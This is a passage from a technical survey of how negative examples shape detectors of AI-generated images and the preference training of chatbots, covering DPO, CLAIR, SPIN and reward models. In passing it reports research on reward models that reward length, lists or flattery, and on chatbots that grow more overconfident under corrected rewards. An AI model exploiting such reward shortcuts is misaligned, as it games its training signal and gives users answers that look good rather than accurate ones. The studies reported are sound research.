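Blur removes fine detail, so the detector has to use traces that survive it, and these turned out to be more widely shared among GANs. SAN leaves traces only in the fine detail it adds to low-resolution photographs, so a detector that relies less on such detail misses them. Wang and colleagues could not clearly explain the drop on swapped faces. Altering one image in ten instead of half gave a better compromise, with an average of 92.6.

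The variety of the training pictures affected the average more than blur did. Increasing the number of object and scene categories from 2 to 16 raised the average from 81.3 to 91.4. The detector also worked on StyleGAN2, a GAN released after the main experiments, with an average precision of 99.1. But it did no better than chance on faces that people had altered in Photoshop. Wang and colleagues also warned that the detector's success might not last.

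### Anything without the pattern counts as a photograph

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested the same detector on newer kinds of generator. Most were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The table gives the percentage of each kind of image that the detector labelled correctly.

| Generator | Photographs | Generated images |
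|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6 | 62.9 |
| GauGAN | 99.4 | 59.1 |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6 | 3.1 |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1 | 4.7 |
| DALL-E (open version) | 99.6 | 4.9 |

On the last three rows, the detector called nearly everything a photograph rather than guessing. Ojha and colleagues conclude that it had learned to look for a pattern typical of GANs and treat any image without it as real. This rule is enough in training, and recognising one pattern is easier than learning all the ways an image can be a photograph. A diffusion image resembles neither training set in the relevant respects, so the training data do not determine its score.

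A badly placed threshold explains some of the errors. When Ojha and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test set, accuracy on BigGAN rose from 59 to 82 percent. Accuracy on latent diffusion rose only from 51 to 63 percent, so the detector could hardly separate those images from photographs at any threshold.

"Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models" used features from CLIP's image encoder, which had not been trained to separate real images from generated ones. One method kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Another gave each test image the label of its nearest neighbour among the training images. With ProGAN images as the only negatives, both methods averaged about 82 to 84 percent accuracy on diffusion models and DALL-E, compared with 53 to 58 percent for the fully trained networks. Keeping the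 weights fixed was essential, because training the whole CLIP encoder on the same images lowered accuracy on latent diffusion to 51 percent.

A fixed encoder makes it harder for the classifier to isolate one faint pattern, but it does not remove other differences between the generated images and the photographs.

### Compression and size as shortcuts

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six collections, including those of Wang and Ojha, in which most or all of the photographs were JPEG-compressed and the generated images were stored without loss. JPEG saves space by discarding detail, which leaves faint marks in the pixels. If every photograph has these marks and no generated image does, an ideal detector could separate the two using the marks alone.

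The GenImage dataset contains images from eight generators and photographs from ImageNet. Detectors trained on it mistook many more of the generated images for photographs when those images were compressed, even at the high JPEG quality of 95. This alone doesn't prove that the detectors relied on compression, because compression might also destroy the traces that generators leave.

One experiment tested whether a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney was relying on JPEG compression. It used photographs of faces, which contain no traces of a generator. The detector recognised 80.5 percent of them as real when they were uncompressed, 94.8 percent after JPEG compression at quality 95, and 100 percent at quality 60. Only the compression had changed, so the detector was treating JPEG marks as evidence of a photograph.

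Image size was another clue to whether an image was generated. Each generator in GenImage produces square images of one fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide, whereas the photographs vary. The detector resizes every image to 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the original size. Grommelt and colleagues first matched the compression and then tested detectors on photographs of different sizes. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images made most of its mistakes on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The detector trained on Midjourney images did worse on large photographs.

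They then built a matched training set. Every image had JPEG quality 96, the photographs measured 450 to 550 pixels on each side, and the generated images came from the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. Each ImageNet category had equal numbers of photographs and generated images. This left 75,000 training images instead of about 320,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 percent for one standard network and from 74.1 to 85.8 percent for another.

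Matching the compression alone improved transfer between generators only slightly, so most of the gain came from the later changes, which included balancing image sizes and categories. Matching the compression did make the detectors more robust, raising average accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 from 53.9 to 67.2 percent.

Although accuracy rose in other cases, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, which also generates 512-pixel images. Grommelt and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the earlier scores had overstated how well detectors transfer between generators whose images are the same size.

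Their analysis also shows a limit of randomly compressing the training images, as Wang and colleagues had done. If the photographs are already JPEG files, this compresses them a second time but the generated images only once, and a detector can learn that difference.

### Copying photographs through an autoencoder

Selecting similar photographs leaves differences that the developer didn't think to match. A more direct method is to make each negative from a photograph. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion generate a compressed description of an image, which a decoder turns into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, and the other half, the encoder, turns pixels into such descriptions. Passing a photograph through the encoder and then the decoder gives a copy that looks the same and has the same size, but whose pixels come from the decoder. If the developer saves both versions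 in the same way, subject, size and format cancel out of the density ratio.

Rajan and colleagues trained a detector called AlignedForensics this way. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that such detectors work well on images from generators that use the same autoencoder but have trouble with images from others. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) therefore adds a second set of negatives, which an image-sharpening network restores from the same photographs, so that training covers two kinds of trace.

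Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found that copying also makes an image slightly smoother than its original, so a detector can learn that smooth images are generated. To counter this, Pandey added hard positives, which are photographs labelled as real and blurred to lose as much detail as copying does. Without them, the detector's false alarm rate on slightly blurred photographs rose from 5.0 to 29.8 percent.

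The next table compares this detector with others that use the same fixed encoder, Meta's DINOv3. It gives the percentage of generated images that each detector catches at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of photographs. Synthbuster contains images from nine generators, and Chameleon contains images from the web.

| Negatives in training | GenImage | GenImage, worst generator | Synthbuster | Chameleon |
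|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 generated images | 80.3 | 32.4 | 78.4 | 73.2 |
| 162,000 generated images (SimLBR) | 85.3 | 45.0 | 80.3 | 84.0 |
| Autoencoder copies | 81.0 | 50.9 | 70.1 | 63.0 |
| Autoencoder copies, plus blurred photographs as positives (Déjà VAE) | 87.5 | 64.2 | 84.5 | 33.9 |

On GenImage, a detector trained without any generated images did slightly better than one trained on 162,000 of them. The detectors in the last two rows also differ in which DINOv3 layers they use and how they resize images. The choice of layers matters a great deal on Chameleon. When Déjà VAE used the final layer instead of the middle ones, it caught 61.2 percent of the generated images there, but its score on GenImage fell to 79.5.

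### Which trace the copies teach

The idea behind Déjà VAE suggests a test that needs no training. An image that has already come from a decoder should change very little when it passes through the same autoencoder again, whereas a photograph should change more. Pandey measured the change with DINOv3 and found that the test depends on the exact decoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4's own decoder exposed 99 percent of its images, but a fine-tuned version of that decoder exposed only 26 percent. Two official versions of the autoencoder for Stable Diffusion XL, with only slightly different weights, exposed 100 and 7 percent of the same images. (Pandey identified the matching version only after the planned test had failed.)

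Trained detectors are less specific. When Pandey retrained Déjà VAE with copies from Stable Diffusion 1's original decoder instead of the fine-tuned one, it detected 5 to 8 points more of the images from versions 1.3 and 1.4, and about 2 points fewer from version 2, which uses the fine-tuned decoder. But the trace is fragile, and a single resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, lowered Déjà VAE's detection rate by 19 to 27 points. SimLBR, which relies more on content, lost at most 8. Because their weaknesses differ, combining the two helped. SimLBR and a version of Déjà VAE that also takes the copy as input caught 91.5 percent of generated images on GenImage, 91.9 on Synthbuster and 87.1 on Chameleon.

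The parts of a picture that aren't fabricated can also carry an autoencoder's trace. Many editing tools pass a whole photograph through an autoencoder to change one part of it, which leaves traces everywhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) mapped the pixels that influenced a detector's decision and found them across the whole of such pictures. When the researchers confined the changes to the edited region, the influential pixels were concentrated there. Detectors did no better than chance on edits by RePaint, which works directly on pixels and leaves the rest of the photograph intact.

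### Shortcuts in the tests

Pandey found that every photograph in Chameleon is 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A classifier given only the width would therefore misclassify only one of the roughly 26,000 images. A high score on Chameleon is thus weak evidence that a detector has found traces of generation, although this doesn't prove that any particular detector uses the width.

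Even when photographs are carefully matched to generated images, the matching method can change which detector performs better. Synthbuster's photographs are much larger than its generated images, so Pandey tried two ways of matching their sizes, shrinking the photographs or cropping small pieces from them at full resolution. Déjà VAE caught 4.4 points more generated images than SimLBR when the photographs were shrunk, but 9.7 points fewer when they were cropped, although the generated images were identical in both tests. Neither method is neutral, because shrinking changes a photograph's fine detail, while cropping preserves the camera's detail but shows only a small part of the scene.

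### Detectors on images from 2025 and 2026

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 with photographs of similar subjects, all saved as JPEG. The paper tests 15 detectors as published, then retrains them on 5 percent of the collection, which includes roughly 240 images from each generator. The table gives the percentage of images that each of four detectors labelled correctly.

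| Detector | Photographs, as published | Generated images, as published | Photographs, retrained | Generated images, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' network | 96.2 | 9.4 | 83.1 | 86.6 |
| Ojha and colleagues' linear classifier | 54.8 | 50.9 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| AIDE (2025) | 99.3 | 0.1 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| LTD (2026) | 96.3 | 3.7 | 76.4 | 97.8 |

Most of the published detectors again classified nearly every image as a photograph. Ojha and colleagues' classifier avoided that bias, but its accuracy was close to chance, so fixed features were not a lasting solution. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the detectors, because no published version had an average precision above 59.2.

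Changing the negatives made more difference than changing the network design. After retraining, Wang and colleagues' old network reached 84.8 percent overall, fourth of the 17 designs compared. Ding and colleagues' detector came first with 88.5 percent. These figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors would handle a new generator, because the same 26 generators supplied both the training and the test images. The JPEG step applied to all the images may also have helped the detectors identify the photographs, because photographs from the web have usually been compressed before.

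A harder test uses fakes that people have circulated. For *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts, and assembled 600 generated or edited images and 638 photographs of related subjects. Three of the ten detectors they tested had learned from negatives made from photographs. DRCT reconstructs photographs with a diffusion model. DDA, from *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025), also matches the fine detail of each copy to its original. B-Free, from *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), regenerates photographs and replaces parts of them.

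B-Free and DDA came first and second among the ten detectors, with balanced accuracies of 66.6 and 64.6 percent, while DRCT reached 57.8. B-Free wrongly flagged just 3 percent of the photographs as fake, but it caught only 36 percent of the fakes. All ten detectors scored lower than their averages across eight earlier benchmarks. They were also worse at ranking fakes above photographs, so the threshold was not the only problem.

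Yu and colleagues' fakes are probably harder to detect partly because of how the team found them. B-Free's developers had also tested on images from social networks, but those collections used tags to find the fakes, which favours images that people openly present as generated. Yu and colleagues followed news events and misleading claims, so they also found small edits, which leave most of the image a photograph. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

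General-purpose models that read both images and text did better, with Gemini 3.8 Flash reaching 79.2 percent. These models can use evidence other than pixel traces. Kimi K3 identified a picture of the Hollywood sign burning as fake partly from information that the sign had survived the fire. Some models also benefited from the text around an image. On the 126 fakes that Yu and colleagues could crop out of a post or collage, Gemini caught 78 percent before cropping and 60 percent after. A caption or watermark can be good evidence, but a detector that depends on it will miss the same fake when somebody reposts the picture alone.

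### Spotting damage to learn about objects

Jenni and Favaro (2018), in *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts*, also trained a network to tell real images from altered ones, but they wanted it to learn general features for recognising objects. A decoder's traces are an unwanted cue for that purpose, so they passed the real images through an autoencoder too, which put the traces in both sets. In AlignedForensics, by contrast, the negative is a copy of a photograph that has been autoencoded but not otherwise altered.

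To make a negative, the researchers encoded an image as an eight-by-eight grid, with each cell describing a patch of about 18 by 18 pixels. They erased about half the cells and replaced them with local averages. A repair network then filled the gaps with plausible texture while training to fool the classifier. It could change only the erased cells, so it could make each patch look natural but could not restore the whole object. The classifier also had to predict which cells had been erased, which made it focus on the damaged areas.

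Jenni and Favaro tested these precautions by training a classifier on the resulting features to recognise the objects in STL10.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method, half the cells erased | 79.9 |
| Original photographs instead of autoencoder copies as real images | 75.0 |
| No prediction of the missing cells | 78.4 |
| No repair network | 54.7 |
| One cell in ten erased | 70.9 |
| Seven cells in ten erased | 81.1 |

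Repair mattered most, because without it the damage is obvious from local texture and the classifier doesn't need to learn what objects look like. Erasing too few cells also hurt, probably because the damage then seldom affects an important part of an object. Using untouched photographs as the real images lowered the score by 5 points, which fits the concern that the classifier would learn to recognize the decoder's traces. The precautions may not remove every trivial cue, since only damaged images pass through the repair network, which can leave its own traces.

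The features transferred well by the standards of 2018. On the Pascal VOC collection, a network that started from them scored 69.8 percent at naming the objects in a picture, compared with 53.3 percent from random weights and 79.9 percent after training on ImageNet's labels. A linear classifier trained on the fixed features reached 38.9 percent on ImageNet, compared with 35.4 percent for the best earlier method without labels and 50.5 percent for a similar network trained with labels. SimCLR later did far better on ImageNet, with a much larger network. On Places, a collection of scenes, the features reached 37.3 percent, close to the 39.4 percent of features learned from ImageNet's labels.

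## Preference training and the choice of rejected answers

Developers train chatbots partly by showing them which of two answers to a prompt is better. Each training example contains the prompt x, a chosen answer y_w (w for winner) and a rejected answer y_l (l for loser), which is the negative. A person or a language model may compare the two, or the developer may assume that the stronger of two models wrote the better answer. The intended concept is quality, which is harder to define than whether a program works or a summary is faithful.

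### Two losses that use only the difference

One approach is to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(x, y). Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula for the probability that y_w is the better answer, which is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logistic loss is therefore

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

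Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to write answers that score highly.

The preference loss is InfoNCE with a single negative, so any term added equally to both scores cancels. If the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two distributions, the best score is again the log density ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot without a separate reward model. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, explain that it uses the same loss with the reward

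r_θ(x, y) = β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability the model now gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a fixed setting. The loss depends only on how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has changed than the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, it is 0.31 if the chosen answer gains 10 nats and the rejected one stays the same. It is also 0.31 if the chosen answer loses 20 nats and the rejected one loses 30, so DPO can succeed while making the better answer less likely.

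### One prompt with three rejected answers

Suppose a user asks how to renew a library book, and the chosen answer is "Log in to your account, choose the book and press Renew. You can renew it twice unless someone has reserved it." The table pairs it with three possible rejected answers.

| Rejected answer | What differs | Rules that favour the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to your account, choose the book and press Renew. | Ten words and two facts are missing | Give complete answers; write more |
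| The chosen answer with "once" instead of "twice" | One fact | Give the correct limit; prefer "twice" |
| Great question! Renewing is easy! Just ask at the desk and they will renew it as often as you like. (By a weaker model) | Facts, advice, tone and punctuation | Be accurate; mention accounts; avoid exclamation marks; write like the stronger model |

A language model's log-probability for an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the tokens before the first difference add the same amount to both answers and cancel in DPO's loss. When the rejected answer is the short one, the whole first sentence cancels, and DPO teaches the model to continue instead of stopping. When it is the wrong one, everything before "twice" cancels. If the model hasn't already learned the library's rules, this pair can teach it only that one fact, but many such pairs on subjects it has learned might teach it to prefer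 answers that are true according to what it has learned.

The weaker model's answer differs from the preferred answer in the most ways and gives the least information about which differences matter. If every rejected answer in the training set came from that model, the model being trained could lower the loss just by learning to disfavor exclamation marks, which the weaker model uses.

### Revising an answer instead of replacing it

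D'Oosterlinck and colleagues try to remove irrelevant differences between the chosen and rejected answers. In their method, CLAIR, the model being trained writes the rejected answer, and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, revises it as little as possible to produce the chosen one. In one example, the model counts two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three, and the revision corrects the number.

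They compared CLAIR with three other kinds of pair, using the same 32,000 prompts, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO and four other methods. The table gives the gain in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. The model scored about 41 percent on it before this training. "Shared tokens" is the proportion of distinct tokens in a pair that occur in both answers.

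| Chosen and rejected answers | Shared tokens (%) | June test, DPO | June test, best method | August test, DPO | August test, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two by other models, ranked by a judge | 18 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Two by the model itself, ranked by a judge | 39 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over the model's | 24 | −5.0 | 2.5 | −3.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over the model's answer (CLAIR) | 43 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

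GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both of the last two sets, so the difference in results comes from revising answers instead of writing new ones. With DPO, revisions did better than independent answers by 5.6 and 8.2 points. The best method for the independent answers was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answers and ignores the rejected ones. The independent answers were therefore useful, but contrasting them with the model's own answers made training less effective.

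Revisions had no such advantage over judged pairs of the model's own answers. With DPO they did slightly worse on the August test and much worse on the June one. They did better only with APO-zero, a loss that explicitly raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The 7.7-point gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected by its score on the test itself. The average checkpoint gained 2.9 points, compared with at most 1.6 for the model's own judged answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, the judged pairs did better.

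The revisions were also less minimal than the name suggests. They shared only slightly more tokens with the originals than two separate answers from the same model shared with each other.

### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether the chosen answer needs to be good at all. They first tested this with a countable feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per answer.

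| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |

No chosen answer in the training data had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn almost every word into one. The pairs indicate that more headings are better, but not how many are too many. The reversed and equal pairs rule out the possibility that DPO training adds headings regardless of the pairs used.

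The effect was much smaller in a test of general quality. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

The main experiment applied preference training to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had previously been trained only to imitate example answers. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, and a smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones.

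| Pairs | Average of 11 benchmarks, writer of chosen answers | Average, trained model | GSM8K, writer of chosen answers | GSM8K, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 | | 76.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | | 63.0 | | 84.2 |

Much larger models wrote the answers in the original Tülu 3 pairs, and GPT-4o ranked them. Pairs from two small Qwen models worked as well. More than a third of the Qwen pairs' gain was on AlpacaEval 2, but the two sets of pairs also perform equally well on the other ten benchmarks.

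On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 percent and the untrained Tülu model scored 31.2, so Tülu could also have improved by imitating Qwen 3B's chosen answers. The GSM8K results for Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3B are better evidence, because both models scored below the Tülu model that their answers improved.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Examples that both teachers label the same way have no effect, so the teachers' shared mistakes cancel. They prove that if a student is right 80 percent of the time and its teachers 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of such teacher pairs can improve it, provided there are more than 2,000 input features. For the proof, they draw the teachers at random, so the teachers' mistakes seldom coincide with the student's. Real language models learn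 from similar text, so they probably share more mistakes.

### What makes a difference useful

The two papers seem to give conflicting advice. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend pairs whose answers differ in few ways, whereas Geng and colleagues succeeded with answers that two models had written independently. In tests with 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap within a pair grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.

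Both papers can be right if the effect of training depends on how much of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers concerns quality. Two Qwen models probably have similar styles, which would largely cancel out, while GPT-4-turbo and Llama differ in style as well as quality. But the trained models also differed, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training and the Tülu model hadn't. Neither paper varied the overlap between answers while keeping the quality gap fixed, which would test this explanation directly.

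They agree more clearly about DPO's weakness. Geng and colleagues found that training the Tülu model to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell during training, even though both were probably much better than what Tülu would have written.

### The model's own answers as negatives

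*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs no judge. The chosen answers are ones the model has already learned to imitate, and the model itself writes the rejected ones. After each round of training, the updated model writes a new set of rejected answers.

The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference. Let p_data be the distribution of the chosen answers and p_t the model's distribution after round t. The chosen and rejected answers are independent given the prompt, so the ideal reward is log(p_data/p_t) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Setting this equal to β log(p_{t+1}/p_t) gives the result that Chen and colleagues prove,

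p_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) ( p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x) )^(1/β).

With β = 1, an ideal model would match the chosen answers' distribution after one round, and a larger β makes each step smaller. Once p_t equals p_data, any answer is as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one, so the average gradient is zero and learning stops.

SPIN rewards a model for resembling the writer of the chosen answers. If that writer makes a certain mistake as often as the model does, training does not discourage the mistake. Recognising the author is the intended task, as it is for a detector of generated images.

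Chen and colleagues call the chosen answers human, but the ones in their experiment came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated. In one example, the model's answer at first contained made-up exact percentages for how people in Southampton commute. After one round of training, its answer included a disclaimer about lacking current statistics and a general description, much like the chosen answer.

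Four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 prompts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first two rounds added 2.66 and 1.32 points, and the last two added about 1.0 together, which is consistent with a fading signal. Further imitation training on the same data added at most one point. At the start of each round, however, SPIN's average gradient points in the same direction as imitation's, because the log-probability gradients of a model's own samples average to zero. SPIN's advantage must therefore arise later in the round, once the model has moved away from the version that generated the negatives.

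### Testing reward models for length, lists and flattery

Style and quality often vary together in the answers people compare. To separate them, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so both contained traces of rewriting. For each of five features, they made 100 pairs and had three people judge each pair.

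Four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference pairs, preferred the version with lists in 89.5 percent of cases and the longer version in 60.1 percent. These rates alone don't show that the models give style too much weight, because when two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus for lists decides every comparison. Comparing the models' choices with human votes is more informative. The models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 percent of the list comparisons, since people liked lists too, but in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness.

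The bias could have come from the training data. When only one answer in a Skywork pair used lists, it was the chosen one 65.5 percent of the time. Jargon was a much weaker cue: when only one answer used it, that answer was chosen 54.4 percent of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected answer. This cut the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated versions from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but disagreement on individual pairs fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The models had learned roughly how often to prefer these features, but much less about in which answers people prefer them.

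Preference pairs made to teach one trait can also teach a model to favor another. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model to prefer politer answers, which also contained 37 percent more hedging words than the rejected ones. The correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

### Learning who wrote the answer

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied pairs whose chosen and rejected answers come from different writers. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 prompts about safety, then gave each model 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced an answer GPT-4o rated maximally harmful, averaged over the six models.

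| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Who ranked the pair | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-4o | By the model itself | Nobody | 53.8 |
| By a larger model | By the model itself | Nobody | 54.8 |
| The dataset's human-chosen answer | By the model itself | Nobody | 56.5 |
| From a pool of 11 models | From the same pool | Reward model | 22.2 |
| By the model itself | By the model itself | Reward model | 14.3 |

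Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use superficial features to tell which model wrote an answer. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Zhang and colleagues suspected the same shortcut when they trained document retrievers on machine-written negatives.

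The table suggests that most of the gap has another explanation, which is that nobody checked whether the rejected answers in the first three rows were less safe. If the model had properly refused a dangerous request, its refusal still became a negative example. When a reward model ranked answers from all 11 models, the rate was 22.2 percent, only 8 points above the rate for the model's own ranked answers. Mixing answers from different models may account for those 8 points, but unchecked labels could account for much of the remaining 30 or so points.

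The researchers also tried removing particular cues from the pairs with human-chosen answers. The share of harmful answers went from 51 percent to 49 percent when they matched average length, to 60 percent when they removed formatting marks, and to 53 percent when they matched relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so any of these changes may be due to chance. The model could still use authorship as a cue, because the controls left each writer's characteristic vocabulary and tone in place.

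More direct evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), which found that reward models slightly favour answers by the language model they were built from. Reward models trained on Tülu preference data also favoured Tülu's answers more than models trained on Skywork data did.

### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

Removing a single cue can reverse a bias instead of eliminating it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles, to test reward models trained on Skywork. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy items, and the incorrect answer does in Hard items. A model that ignored style would score about the same on both.

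| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Correction for length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 |
| The paper's own method | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 |

After the length correction, the model did worse on elaborate correct answers than on plain ones. A developer who looked only at the Hard items would have seen a 30-point gain. These results come from a single run of the length correction, but the changes are large.

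Balancing the pairs themselves is also difficult. *UNMASK* (2026) searched preference data for surface patterns that predict the label, and found that length still predicted it in a subset designed to be length-neutral. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used a blind baseline (classifiers trained on style alone) and paraphrased the answers, and reports that neither test revealed a stylistic shortcut. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected real votes in which people preferred the shorter answer although the longer one had at least as much formatting. This avoids artefacts of rewriting, but selecting votes that go against a common preference probably also selects a larger share of careless ones.

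Even a well-balanced test may not show what happens when a chatbot trains against the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token. They trained with and without the penalty, using four random seeds per setting. With the penalty, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

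Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether correcting a reward removed a bias or moved it to another feature, because training changes the distribution of answers the chatbot writes. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was published with the evidence needed to tell which had happened. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different chatbots, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in what the chatbots write.
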